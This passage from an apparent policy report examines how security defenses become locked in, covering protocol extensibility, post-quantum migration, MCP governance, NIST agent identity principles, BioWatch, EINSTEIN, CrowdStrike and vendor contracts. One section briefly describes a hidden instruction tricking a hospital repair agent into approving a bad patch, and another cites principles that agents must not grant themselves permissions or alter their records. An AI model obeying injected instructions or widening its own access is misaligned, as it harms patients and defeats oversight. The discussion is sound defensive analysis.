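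Bortzmeyer (2020), in *RFC 8701*, attributes such mistakes to programmers who are hurried or careless, skim the standard and test their work against one or two existing programs. If those programs never send an unknown value, programmers can't tell from the tests whether the new software tolerates one.

*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), which the Internet Architecture Board published as RFC 9170, concludes that people can reliably change a protocol only if they regularly use the parts designed for change. A standard may permit new versions, but if nobody introduces one for ten years, too much software will depend on the old one. Sending meaningless values to keep those parts in use is second best to introducing real features.

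One example is the TLS extension that a browser uses to name the website it wants. Its designers allowed for several kinds of name but defined only one, the ordinary host name. Developers wrote software that assumed there would never be another kind, so adding one is no longer practical.

GREASE tests only whether software ignores an unknown value in a particular place, not whether it can handle a longer message or a new order of steps. It also depends on products with so many users, such as Chrome, that server operators can't ignore their failures. If a small vendor of an AI defense sent unknown values through a hospital's firewall and the connection failed, the hospital might blame the vendor.

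### Cryptographic agility and its cost

*Cryptographic agility* is the ability to replace an encryption algorithm without replacing the system that uses it. The IETF's main guidance on it is RFC 7696 (2015), by Russ Housley. Algorithms get weaker over time as researchers find better attacks and computers get faster, so Housley recommends that a protocol label the algorithm it is using, so that two devices can agree on another one. The protocol should also name at least one algorithm that every product must support, and its maintainers should be able to change that choice without rewriting the rest of the protocol.

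For a time, both old and new methods have to work, and an attacker can exploit this with a *downgrade attack*. Suppose a browser and a server both support a strong method and a weak one. An attacker who controls the network between them can delete the strong method from the list the browser sends, so the server chooses the weak one.

To defend against this, both sides usually compare a protected summary of the whole handshake at the end, which would reveal the deletion. This fails if the attacker can break the weak method during the handshake and forge the summary too. In 2015, researchers showed that this was possible with an attack called Logjam, which made servers use 512-bit keys, a holdover from US export restrictions of the 1990s. Among the million most popular websites, about 8% of secure servers still accepted these keys, although the government had relaxed the restrictions around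 2000.

Agility requires removing old methods as well as adding new ones. Housley warns that too many choices make a protocol harder to implement correctly, and that organizations tend to keep weak algorithms for compatibility. For this reason, TLS 1.3 offers far fewer combinations than its predecessor.

Some designers reject negotiation altogether. WireGuard, a program for private network connections, uses one fixed set of algorithms, so an attacker cannot force it to use weaker ones. If one algorithm turns out to be insecure, every user has to install a new version. That suits a company that can update all its computers in a week, but it would be a bad fit for a hospital with some devices that can't be updated for a year.

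A hospital's repair service could apply the same principle to AI models. It might record which model and checks approved each repair, so that the vendor could replace either. But if the service accepted approvals from any model it had ever used, an attacker could look for a bad repair that only the oldest and weakest model would approve. The hospital would need to set a date on which old approvals stopped counting.

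### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The largest current test of agility is the replacement of encryption that a powerful quantum computer could break. Such a computer does not yet exist, but attackers can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting deadline as an inequality. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*,

where *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long the migration takes and *z* is how long it will be until somebody has a suitable computer. If medical records must stay private for 25 years and a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, it is already late unless that computer is at least 33 years away.

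NIST began a public competition for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. The long evaluation caught some serious mistakes. SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, had been studied for several years when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had tried SIKE on real connections in 2019, but they had combined it with a conventional method, so its failure did not expose the connections to an ordinary attacker. Combining methods lets engineers learn from a new design before they have to rely on it.

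Adoption has been fast where a few companies control the software. Google made a combined method the default in desktop Chrome in 2024, and in October 2025 Cloudflare reported that most of the traffic people sent to its network used post-quantum encryption. But the change also exposed another old assumption, that a browser's first message fits in a single network packet. The new method's public key takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the conventional one, so the message often no longer fits. Some servers and firewalls failed when it arrived in two packets.

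Digital signatures will likely take longer to replace, because certificate companies, browsers and device makers all have to change. Some devices also have the key that checks software updates permanently built into a chip, so their owners may have to replace the hardware, as with WEP. A NIST draft from November 2024 proposed discouraging the most common older methods after 2030 and prohibiting them after 2035. These deadlines give buyers a reason to ask about replacement before buying a device that may last 15 years.

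### Why defenders need standards early

Postponing standards until a technology settles also has a drawback, because defenders without a common format can't easily share findings or combine tools. Before 1999, makers of security products each used their own names for software flaws, so a customer with two scanners could not tell whether both had found the same problem. That year, the US research organization MITRE began assigning common identifiers, known as CVE numbers. A hospital can now use these to match a warning from one company with a repair from another.

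The savings grow with the number of tools. If *n* AI systems each need to connect to *m* other programs, developers have to write up to *n* × *m* connectors. With a common format, each system and each program needs only one, for a total of *n* + *m*. For 5 AI systems and 20 hospital programs, that is 25 connectors instead of 100. The Japanese technology outlet @IT uses the same formula in *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* to explain the rapid spread of a protocol for AI agents, presenting *n* + *m* as an idealized figure that the real number approaches.

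An early standard can also reduce lock-in to a supplier, because a hospital can replace one product without rebuilding its links to the others. A standard is most dangerous when it locks in something that is likely to improve. CVE numbers have lasted partly because they only identify a flaw, so people can find and repair it however they like. The old password rules specified a method, so they became harmful when the method turned out to be bad.

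### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent needs a way to search databases, run programs and send requests to other services. The most widely used standard for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. A hospital's repair agent could use it to look up a device in the inventory, run a test and open a maintenance request.

Its installed base is already large. Developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold increase in monthly downloads during the year.

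The protocol's fifth version was published on July 28, 2026, and was still current in late November. It changed the basic way agents and services communicate. Previously, they started with a handshake and then shared a session, so a company with several servers had to send each agent back to the same server or share session records among them. In the new version, every request includes the information needed to answer it, so any server can respond. A service that needs to remember something gives the agent a label, which the agent returns with later requests.

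This change came from developers' experience running large services, where sessions had proved inconvenient. It also forced anyone who depended on sessions to migrate. Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, points out that the maintainers deleted sessions and the handshake without first marking them for removal.

Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are among the foundation's members, but MCP's governance rules give technical authority to individuals and reserve no seats for companies. Anyone can propose a change, but only contributors the project has accepted as members can submit edits directly to the specification. Six core maintainers (as of November 2026) and two lead maintainers vote on proposals.

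Model Context Protocol's lead maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers. Under the project's contributor rules, they hold the role for life. One of them, David Soria Parra, co-invented the protocol at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, worked at Anthropic when he took the role in April 2026, according to the project's announcement. So although the protocol has a neutral legal home, people from its original developer retain considerable influence. The lead maintainers' powers may help them make difficult changes quickly, but a hospital or competing company that disagrees with them has little recourse apart from persuading other users to adopt a modified copy.

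Until 2026, MCP had no regular procedure for retiring features. Its maintainers added support for sending requests in batches in March 2025 and removed it in June. They also deprecated an older connection method, meaning that developers should stop using it, but set no removal date. At a meeting in March 2026, large companies complained that supporting past versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt".

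The policy that followed, which Model Context Protocol has now adopted, divides features into active, deprecated and removed. The maintainers have to justify each deprecation publicly and explain what developers should use instead. They must then wait at least 12 months before removing the feature, or 90 days if it poses an active security risk. They can also leave it in place for much longer, because the policy doesn't require them to remove it when the waiting period ends.

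Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists four features that the maintainers deprecated in July 2026, including an older way for an agent to register itself with a service. Under the normal rules, the maintainers cannot remove any of the four before July 2027. They had not yet removed anything under the deprecation policy. The release announcement promised a year's notice before the removal of an older connection method, but the list allows removal three months after the policy took effect.

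The policy also does not specify how long the main software kits must support an old version. If a kit supported only the newest version, a developer who seldom updated could miss the whole warning period and find a feature gone. Developers who don't use the official kits may receive no automatic warning. The maintainers can retire a feature because few people use it, but they have no shared data on use.

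Old and new versions can work side by side. Under Model Context Protocol's versioning rules, each request in the current version includes the version it uses. A server that doesn't support that version replies with a list of those it does, and the agent can try again. This is the kind of agility Housley recommends, and it has the same drawback. The July version closes a security hole by requiring agents to check which login service has answered them, but a hospital that still accepts older agents for compatibility may leave the hole open for them. Encryption normally prevents an outsider from changing the version in a request, so a forgotten old agent is probably a greater risk than a classic downgrade attack.

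MCP has released five versions in 20 months, which has also given it the regular practice at changing that Thomson and Pauly recommend, but this may become harder to keep up. The July version puts the name of each request and tool where firewalls can easily read it, so a hospital can block dangerous actions before they reach a server. If makers program firewalls to reject every unfamiliar name, however, they could obstruct later versions, much as school web filters obstructed TLS 1.3. Occasionally sending meaningless names, as GREASE does, would expose some of these firewalls early. This would have to be done in a test environment, since a hospital may have good reason to block unknown actions on live equipment.

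In September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation introduced the first official MCP examination for engineers, which @IT reports is based on the July version. The examination tests people and does not approve products, so it is a weaker constraint than a legal requirement. It could still help keep that version in use if employers relied on it and the foundation did not update the questions.

### Official work on agent security

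Governments have not yet settled on a detailed security standard for AI agents. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* set out a US program to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agent security. It warned that without reliable agents and compatible systems, developers could face a fragmented market and slow adoption. NIST can study gaps and publish voluntary guidelines, but it does not control MCP or decide when to retire its old versions.

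The most developed part concerns identity, meaning how a system can tell which agent is acting, on whose behalf and with what permission. On October 27, 2026, NIST published ten principles on this in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only limited, temporary access that people can revoke. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

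Under these principles, a hospital's repair agent could not give itself permission to restart a ventilator, however convincing its reasons. The principles mostly describe results and leave the method open, so they should age better than the 2004 password rules. A stronger model would still need a limited identity and an accurate record, although the hospital might give it wider permissions.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully satisfy every principle. Its staff plan to test commercial products and then publish a practice guide with example designs and details of how to build them. Hospitals need that level of detail because engineers cannot work out what to install from a principle alone. But the guide could also make the products available in 2026 or 2027 the accepted way to meet the principles, especially if auditors copied its examples into their checklists.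 NIST could reduce this risk by giving each example a review date and publishing tests that other designs could also pass.

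## How suppliers, contracts and agencies keep old defenses running

The hospital group may find the vendor hard to leave even if the repair service follows every current standard, because the group's records, staff training and contracts will all make staying easier. Government agencies have a further reason to keep an old defense. Their officials have requested its budget and answered for its failures, and they may lose staff if it closes.

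### What it costs to leave a supplier

After three years, the service would hold a record of its repairs, including those that failed, and of the machines engineers had told it to leave alone. If only the vendor's software could read this record, a replacement would have to start without it. The staff would also have to learn the new service and reconnect every program that exchanged data with the old one.

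The successor would then need approval from the group's security, legal and clinical staff, and perhaps from its insurer. Attackers face few such delays, as Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggests that buyers' approvals could cover every new release in an approved product line. Defenders would then get better models sooner, but only from their current supplier. A rival would still need a full review, so these approvals would also make the current supplier harder to replace.

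The contract may also include a minimum term, automatic renewal or a fee for exporting data. Switching is also risky, because two security programs that control the same computer functions can interfere with each other. Engineers may have to remove the old program before they install the new one, which leaves the device unprotected in between. If both can run side by side, the hospital pays for both during the overlap. At $100,000 a month for the extra service, a six-month overlap adds $600,000.

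Old defenses sometimes survive because of the firms that use them rather than the suppliers. The firms that Murphy and Stone describe often keep old systems out of inertia, or because their managers doubt that anyone will attack them. These firms tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack, and they rarely have to pay for the harm that a breach does to customers. Making contracts easier to exit would do little for a hospital whose managers don't intend to change suppliers.

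### BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003 to detect biological attacks by testing particles in the air. Its collectors draw air through filters, usually for 24 hours, and workers take the filters to a laboratory. There they are tested with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to identify. The whole process can take up to 36 hours.

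The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined BioWatch several times. According to its 2015 report, *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements*, DHS had the first collectors running within 80 days of the president's announcement because it adapted existing equipment. DHS later expanded the system to more than 30 areas and about 600 collectors.

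From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch produced 149 alarms, about one a month, and none came from an attack. Most came from a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia. Scientists had never had a reason to study how common such relatives were in the environment. DHS adopted more selective tests in 2011 and 2012, and no alarms followed through 2014. GAO did not establish that the new tests caused the whole decline, because the yearly totals had varied a lot before. Still, the deployment showed that harmless relatives can set off alarms, and any later system that identifies germs by their DNA will need to account for them.

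DHS learned much less about how well BioWatch worked. Its officials said the system could detect an attack big enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they never set the technical requirements that would have let anyone test that claim. Without those requirements, the department also could not reliably judge whether a proposed upgrade was worth its price.

The department has tried three times to improve or replace the system. The table draws on GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021) and, for the last entry, Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

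| Project | Planned improvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 3 | An automatic laboratory in a box, with results in six hours or less | DHS canceled it in April 2014 because the benefits did not clearly justify the cost |
| Biodetection Technology Enhancement | Upgrades to BioWatch with existing technology | DHS canceled it in September 2018 after finding no cost-effective upgrade |
| Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) | Sensors and software that detect unusual changes in the air | DHS paused it to assess what it could do |

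Officials' commitment to their own plans made the first failure more likely. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported GAO's finding that department leaders had "established a course" toward buying Generation 3 before anyone defined its mission. In 2012, GAO estimated that the project would cost $5.8 billion through 2028. Nearly all of that was still unspent, so canceling it avoided a much larger commitment. GAO then advised DHS not to upgrade BioWatch until it knew what the existing system could do. The department agreed but went ahead with the second project.

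BD21 had technical problems too. Its sensors could mistake pollen, soil or diesel exhaust for a biological agent, and nobody had ever used the planned software to detect germs in a city. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) warned that even if the software worked as intended, it would probably allow one false alarm a day at each location.

The commission, a privately funded panel led by former officials, had urged DHS in 2015 to shut BioWatch down unless better technology could replace it. Congress did not want to close it before a replacement was ready, so the department kept spending about $80 million a year on it. Requiring a replacement first can preserve a weak system indefinitely if the replacements keep failing. Officials also have a personal reason to accept this requirement, because someone who closes a detector shortly before an attack will get far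 more blame than someone who keeps paying for a poor one.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense found only two remaining arguments for BioWatch. It dismissed the first, that the system deters attackers, but saw some merit in the second, that it makes federal and local officials work together. Those relationships could outlast the equipment, though false alarms damage them.

In April 2026, DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026* invited local agencies to apply for money to run the collectors. It describes the same 24-hour filters and PCR tests, used in more than 30 metropolitan areas.

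It is hard to say how much of this delay comes from lock-in, because none of the three projects had produced a working system to replace BioWatch. The commission argues that better technology did exist. Since 2004, the Pentagon has had a system in which cheap particle counters trigger a second sensor that can detect small amounts of an organism within five minutes. An on-site laboratory then confirms the result. But the Pentagon is a single guarded building with its own laboratory, so its system might not work as well across 30 cities. The money is a clearer loss, because the commission thinks hospitals would probably notice sick patients before BioWatch produced a result. Some of the $80 million a year might have done more good in hospital laboratories.

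### EINSTEIN

EINSTEIN monitors internet traffic entering and leaving US civilian agencies. DHS began it in 2003 as a record of which computers were communicating, and later added tools to detect and block attacks. These tools rely on *signatures*, patterns taken from known attacks.

In January 2016, GAO published an audit of what EINSTEIN could detect. The auditors checked its signatures against 489 known vulnerabilities in five common products, including Adobe Flash and Microsoft Office, and found some coverage for 29, or about 6%. Only 5 of the 23 agencies that were supposed to use the system were receiving its blocking service. DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the program through 2014 but had no measures of how much good it did. The 6% is a share of vulnerabilities rather than attacks, so a few signatures for heavily exploited flaws might still have stopped many intrusions.

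EINSTEIN was most useful after someone else had discovered an attack. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, used its own security tools to find intruders. DHS then added the patterns from that intrusion to EINSTEIN and used it to search for the same attackers elsewhere in the government. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers entered several agencies through a corrupted software update from the company SolarWinds. EINSTEIN had no signature for this attack and missed it. The security firm FireEye exposed the attack that December.

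Officials therefore learned from the program that a central traffic record is valuable, because they can search it once they know what to look for. The program also showed that such a system needs good labels. GAO recommended linking each signature to public vulnerability databases so that staff could see which flaws the signatures covered. Both lessons would apply to an AI system that looked for unfamiliar attacks.

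EINSTEIN's effect on possible successors is less clear. In December 2015, a month before the audit, Congress passed a law requiring civilian agencies to use the system, which gave them a reason to keep it regardless of how well it worked. But DHS was already buying tools to monitor activity inside agencies' networks, and agencies could buy their own. EINSTEIN probably took money and attention from these alternatives without blocking them.

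### SAGE

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) was a network of computers that the US Air Force built in the 1950s to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent data over telephone lines to large computers, which combined it into a picture of the sky. Operators watched the aircraft on screens, selected targets with a light-sensitive pointer and directed fighters toward them.

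The first SAGE center began operating in 1958, a year after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile. SAGE could not stop missiles, and its centers would have been easy targets for them. The Air Force still completed the network in the early 1960s, at a cost of several billion dollars, and ran parts of it until the early 1980s.

SAGE was a great success as a source of knowledge. It made magnetic-core memory a practical product, which became the standard computer memory for about two decades. Each center had two computers so that one could take over if the other failed, and engineers learned to keep such machines running day and night. The project also trained a large share of the country's early programmers. IBM, which built the computers, later used its experience in a reservation system for American Airlines.

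Several of the main technical ideas came from a pilot that preceded the full deployment. In 1953, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology installed core memory in an experimental computer called Whirlwind and used the computer to track aircraft with real radar data from Cape Cod. The full network added mass production, trained staff and experience of continuous operation. The benefits went largely to IBM and the computer industry rather than to air defense.

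In 1960 the Air Force canceled plans for underground SAGE centers with newer transistor-based computers, partly because missiles had become a greater threat than bombers. The original machines, with their tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, stayed in service for another two decades. Keeping them was partly reasonable, since bombers remained a threat and a new system for a declining danger might not have been worth buying. SAGE does not seem to have delayed missile warning much, because the Air Force opened its first missile-warning radar in Greenland around 1960, while it was still building SAGE.

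### The CrowdStrike outage

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a rough test of lock-in, because a major failure gives customers a good reason to leave a supplier. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On July 19, the company sent out an update that made Falcon look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Windows computers crashed, and many could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices failed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

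Few customers left. CrowdStrike doesn't publish how many did, but it reports *gross retention*, the share of subscription revenue that remains after subtracting revenue from customers who left over the past year. Gross retention was just over 97% for the quarter that ended in October 2024, less than half a percentage point lower than before, and was still about 97% at the end of January 2025.

These figures are consistent with lock-in but do not prove it. Many customers had contracts of a year or more, so they had no early chance to leave. CrowdStrike also offered them extra products and longer subscriptions as compensation. Others may have thought that Falcon was still the best product, or that a rival could make the same mistake. A survey of customers who wanted to leave but stayed would be better evidence than a retention rate.

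Existing customers did increase their spending more slowly. *Net retention*, which also includes what the remaining customers add or cut, fell from 119% in January 2024 to 112% a year later. Declining to buy another product is much easier than replacing a program on every computer. If hospitals behave the same way, a vendor that performs badly may lose new sales well before it loses existing customers.

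The outage also led CrowdStrike to release this type of update in stages and let customers delay it, instead of sending it to all customers at once. Customers who stayed benefited from the change, but the outage had already cost them heavily. Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited the company's liability to less than $10 million.

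### Shared weaknesses in AI defenders

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but Lohn describes how an attacker might cause harm on a similar scale if many organizations relied on the same few AI defenders. Copies of the same defender would tend to use the same methods and prefer the same settings, so one weakness could expose all of their users at once. AI systems also tend to be vulnerable to the same kinds of manipulation. A hidden instruction that tricked one hospital's repair agent into approving a bad patch might work at every hospital that uses that agent.

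Lohn adds that this would not be a new kind of risk. A few companies already supply most operating systems, cloud services and antivirus products. AI might reduce the problem, because its users could tell it to vary its designs and decisions, which is hard to arrange among human programmers. But if a repair service wrote the same patch in ten different ways, somebody would have to test all ten. Two copies of a model could also produce different code and still overlook the same flaw.

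This makes it harder to judge whether a supplier is really an alternative. Two repair services might have different names, prices and contracts but send their requests to the same AI model. The hospital group could switch between them and still have the same weakness.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

A hospital can also lose a defense it wanted to keep. Most AI vendors run their models on their own computers or rent access from a model developer, so a customer usually has no copy of the model to keep using.

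Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the 2025 baseline in Team Atlanta's comparison of repair agents, is a recent example. Anthropic told developers on October 28, 2025, that it would retire the model, and switched it off on its own service 114 days later, on February 19, 2026. Anthropic's policy promises at least 60 days' notice for its public models. Notice can be shorter for consumer products. OpenAI announced in late January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so about two weeks later, although developers could still use the model through a separate service.

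The replacements were stronger models, so most users probably benefited. But a hospital that had tested its repair service on hundreds of devices would need to repeat at least some of those tests, because a new model might write better repairs on average and still fail on a particular infusion pump that the old one handled well. If the tests took six months, the hospital could not finish them in 114 days.

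Model developers have sensible reasons to retire old models, since each one takes up computing capacity and needs security maintenance. A vendor can protect itself against retirements by using an *open-weight* model, which others can download and run. The developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, but the hospital might keep using it long after better models appeared. The vendor could use a stronger model for daily work and keep the open-weight model as an emergency substitute.

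### Contract terms that make leaving easier

The hospital group should agree on exit terms before it signs, when it will have the most bargaining power. The contract could require the vendor to keep the service running for six months after either side ends the contract, help move the data, and charge a price fixed in advance. It could also require notice before the vendor changes or loses access to the underlying model.

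**Ownership of records** is less useful if the hospital cannot read them in other software. Since the end of 2023, for example, US rules have required makers of certified health record software to let a hospital export all of its patients' electronic health information. Makers must publish the export format, but each may choose its own, so the next supplier may need to write a converter. For a repair service, the export should include failed repairs, the engineers' exceptions and the model behind each decision. The group could test the export once a year by loading it into another program.

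**A second supplier** gives the buyer a believable threat to leave. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force was unhappy with the reliability of Pratt & Whitney's F100 fighter engine. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative and split its orders between the two companies from 1984. Pratt & Whitney improved its engine and offered better warranties once it faced a rival. But the Air Force had to pay for a second design and keep two sets of spare parts. A hospital group might have a second vendor protect one-fifth of its devices, as long as that vendor used a different AI model.

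**Fixed expiry dates** are easy to postpone. Congress set the legal authority for EINSTEIN to end after seven years, in December 2022, and then extended it. Extension is the natural result when nobody has prepared a replacement in time. An expiry date would be more effective if the contract also set aside money to test alternatives a year before that date.

**Competitive retesting** can provide the missing preparation. Each year, the hospital could test its current service and two rivals on the same set of flaws, then compare the number of correct repairs, the cost and the harm from bad repairs. The test should include some cases that no vendor has seen. The contract could let the hospital leave without penalty if a rival won by an agreed margin. BioWatch shows why the hospital must decide beforehand what counts as good performance, since without that standard even a careful test cannot settle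 whether to keep the old system.

These remedies also help when a vendor withdraws a service. A hospital that has recently tested a second service and can export its records can respond better when its vendor closes, loses a model or raises its price.

### What US federal rules require

The main federal guidance on buying AI is M-25-22, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from about October 2025, and to older contracts when agencies extend them. Agencies are to guard against dependence on one vendor through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and pricing. Contracts must also bar vendors from using an agency's nonpublic data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

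The memorandum leaves most details to each agency. It does not set a maximum contract length or require a second supplier. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products that merely include some AI. It does not bind private hospitals, though a hospital group could borrow its terms.

It is too early to know whether the rules reduce lock-in, and older evidence is mixed. The economist Shane Greenstein studied federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s and early 1980s, when the law already favored open competition. In a 1993 paper, he found that agencies were likely to buy again from the company they already used, even after he controlled for other influences on the choice. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, because a compatible computer saved the agency from rewriting its software. Still, the finding suggests that inviting bids does not by itself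 give rivals an equal chance.

Existing advice has not always reached the people who sign contracts, either. In 2024, GAO examined how six agencies handled restrictive software licenses, such as those that charge more to run a program on a rival's cloud service. Most reported that these licenses raised costs or reduced their choices, and none had fully put in place the guidance it needed to manage them. The fighter engine case is more encouraging, but the Air Force paid to create a competitor. A portability clause costs much less, but it will probably achieve less if no competitor exists.

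### Why suppliers may refuse short contracts

A vendor may have to spend a lot on a new customer before it earns anything. Suppose connecting the repair service to the hospital group's equipment costs the vendor $2 million, and it then earns $100,000 a month above its running costs. It would need 20 months to recover the money, but a one-year contract brings in only $1.2 million. A 50% chance of renewal for a second year raises the expected total to only $1.8 million, so the vendor will either refuse or charge more.

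In 1987, the economist Paul Joskow found a similar pattern in contracts between coal suppliers and power stations. Contracts were longer when one side had to make an investment that would lose much of its value with any other partner, such as a power station built beside a particular mine. Long contracts can therefore be a reasonable way to get something built, though they can also cause lock-in.

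Uncertain demand has also been a problem for biological defense. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for Project BioShield, a commitment to buy vaccines and treatments that had almost no other customers. In 2016, a congressional committee found that some companies had declined to work with DHS on detection technology, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. They complained about how the department dealt with them, not about the length of its contracts, but suppliers have less reason to invest when they doubt their customer.

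The DHS notice of April 2026 gave applicants two weeks to apply and funded three months of work, with any further funding dependent on a later notice. Applicants still had to provide staff to collect samples every day of the year. A local agency that already runs collectors could manage this, but a newcomer would find it hard to hire and train people for only three months. Short terms can therefore protect the existing operator, the opposite of what a buyer wants from them.

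The hospital group could instead sign for three years with the right to leave early by paying whatever part of the $2 million the vendor had not yet recovered. Leaving after 12 months would cost $800,000, and after 20 months it would cost nothing. The vendor would get its investment back, and the managers would know the price of leaving before they signed. They should also ask the vendor to spend the $2 million on connections that follow an open standard, so the successor could use them too.

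## How software resists replacement, and how far AI makes rewriting cheap

A good contract may give the hospital group the right to leave its vendor, but the group's own software can still make leaving difficult. After a few years, the device inventory, the maintenance system and many small scripts will exchange data with the repair service, and their programmers will have adapted them to how that service happens to behave. AI can now rewrite large programs in days, but this helps with some parts of switching far more than others.

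### How programs come to depend on each other

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each thing it does, including things its makers never promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law. The Windows version of the game SimCity, for example, kept reading memory after releasing it to the operating system. This did no harm on Windows 3, but it broke the game on test versions of Windows 95, so Microsoft added code to Windows 95 that detected SimCity and delayed reuse of the memory it had released.

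Suppose a hospital's repair service always lists intensive care devices first in its nightly report, although its manual promises no particular order. An engineer relies on that order and writes a script that checks only the first 50 lines. If a replacement service sent the same information in a different order, the script would no longer check the right devices, and people might not notice because it would still run.

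Software is also hard to replace when its parts can't work separately. If the program that finds flaws and the program that writes repairs share one database and call each other's internal functions, the hospital can't buy a better repair writer without replacing the flaw finder too. Programmers also often assume one operating environment, such as a particular cloud service or a fixed location for files, which causes no problems until the environment changes.

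### The AI Cyber Challenge systems after the contest

All seven finalists in DARPA's competition published their code, so in principle anyone could have used it. More than half a year later, in March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. They examined each team's code and found the same obstacles repeatedly.

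The competition had given every team computers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the organizers shut that environment down after the final. The published systems still depended on it, so someone could download all of the winning system's code and have nowhere to run it. That system, built by Team Atlanta, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes (about 46 terabytes) of cloud storage, and it called Azure's own software to add machines as it ran.

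None of the systems had parts that an outsider could reuse elsewhere. A researcher who wanted to combine the best fuzzer from one team with the best repair agent from another would have had to rebuild one of them inside the other team's system. This also limited what researchers could learn from the competition, because the organizers had scored whole systems and nobody could easily test which technique had produced which result.

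The teams had also duplicated a lot of work. Each had written its own code to track spending on language models, choose among models and test repairs. Whenever a model supplier changed its service, seven teams would have had to make much the same fix.

The table, based on data from Chin and colleagues, shows how many container images each team had built and whether it later offered a way to run its system on one machine. A container image is a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run.

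| Team | Container images | Way to run the system on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 9 or more | None |
| Trail of Bits | 14 or more | Standalone version |
| Theori | 1 | Standalone version |
| Fuzzing Brain | 4 | Standalone version |
| Shellphish | 53 | Installation guide |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 16 | None |
| Lacrosse | 3 or more | None |

Three standalone versions were available, so calling all seven systems unusable was an exaggeration. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) apply that description only to most of the systems. The builders could also still use their own work. Winning teams went on to find flaws in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a printing system, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

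Lack of maintenance may matter as much as the original design. In *OSS-CRS*, the slides for a talk in May, Chin (2026) described the finalists' code as "largely unmaintained". Two projects were archived, three showed no activity and two were active. Even code with well-separated parts gradually stops working if nobody updates it as the tools and models around it change.

Software is much easier to replace before anyone depends on it. Trail of Bits, an AIxCC finalist, changed its software so heavily between the semifinal and the final that its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* calls the second version essentially a from-scratch rebuild. The team kept the high-level design and the ideas that had worked, but it could discard the first program because no customers, stored records or connected devices depended on it. A hospital's vendor would have fewer chances to start over after its first large sale.

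### Moving the winning system to one machine

Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a framework for running cyber reasoning systems on ordinary computers, to show that people could reuse the competition's techniques. They then adapted three of the winner's flaw-finding programs to run on it.

Porting took surprisingly little work. The program for several languages took about three person-days and the one for Java about one. The program for C took more than four because it depended more closely on the competition's way of building software. The porters replaced the code for controlling cloud machines and reporting results to the organizers, but kept the fuzzers, AI agents and main analysis almost unchanged.

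They also reduced the work of migrating by leaving out some components, including backup fuzzers and one that solved equations to find inputs. The equation solver caused compatibility problems on many projects and had contributed only 1.7% of the system's results in the competition.

The team ran the ported system on eight open-source projects for up to 24 hours each, using one machine with 32 processor cores. Each run had a $50 budget for language models. The system found ten previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. When the March paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one and not yet responded to the other six.

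Later counts differ. The August version reports seven bugs in six projects, one of them high severity, while Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, credits Team Atlanta with finding 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects using the same framework. By either count, the port found real flaws. But nobody has published a test of both systems on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the smaller one performs as well as the original.

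The person-days also understate the effort an outside team would need. Several of the porters had helped build the winning system, and they say the work required understanding its internal structure. A hospital that took over a failed vendor's code would first have to learn how that code is structured. But the August version describes ports of components from every finalist, which suggests that the method works for other teams' code too.

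### Interfaces that stay while the parts change

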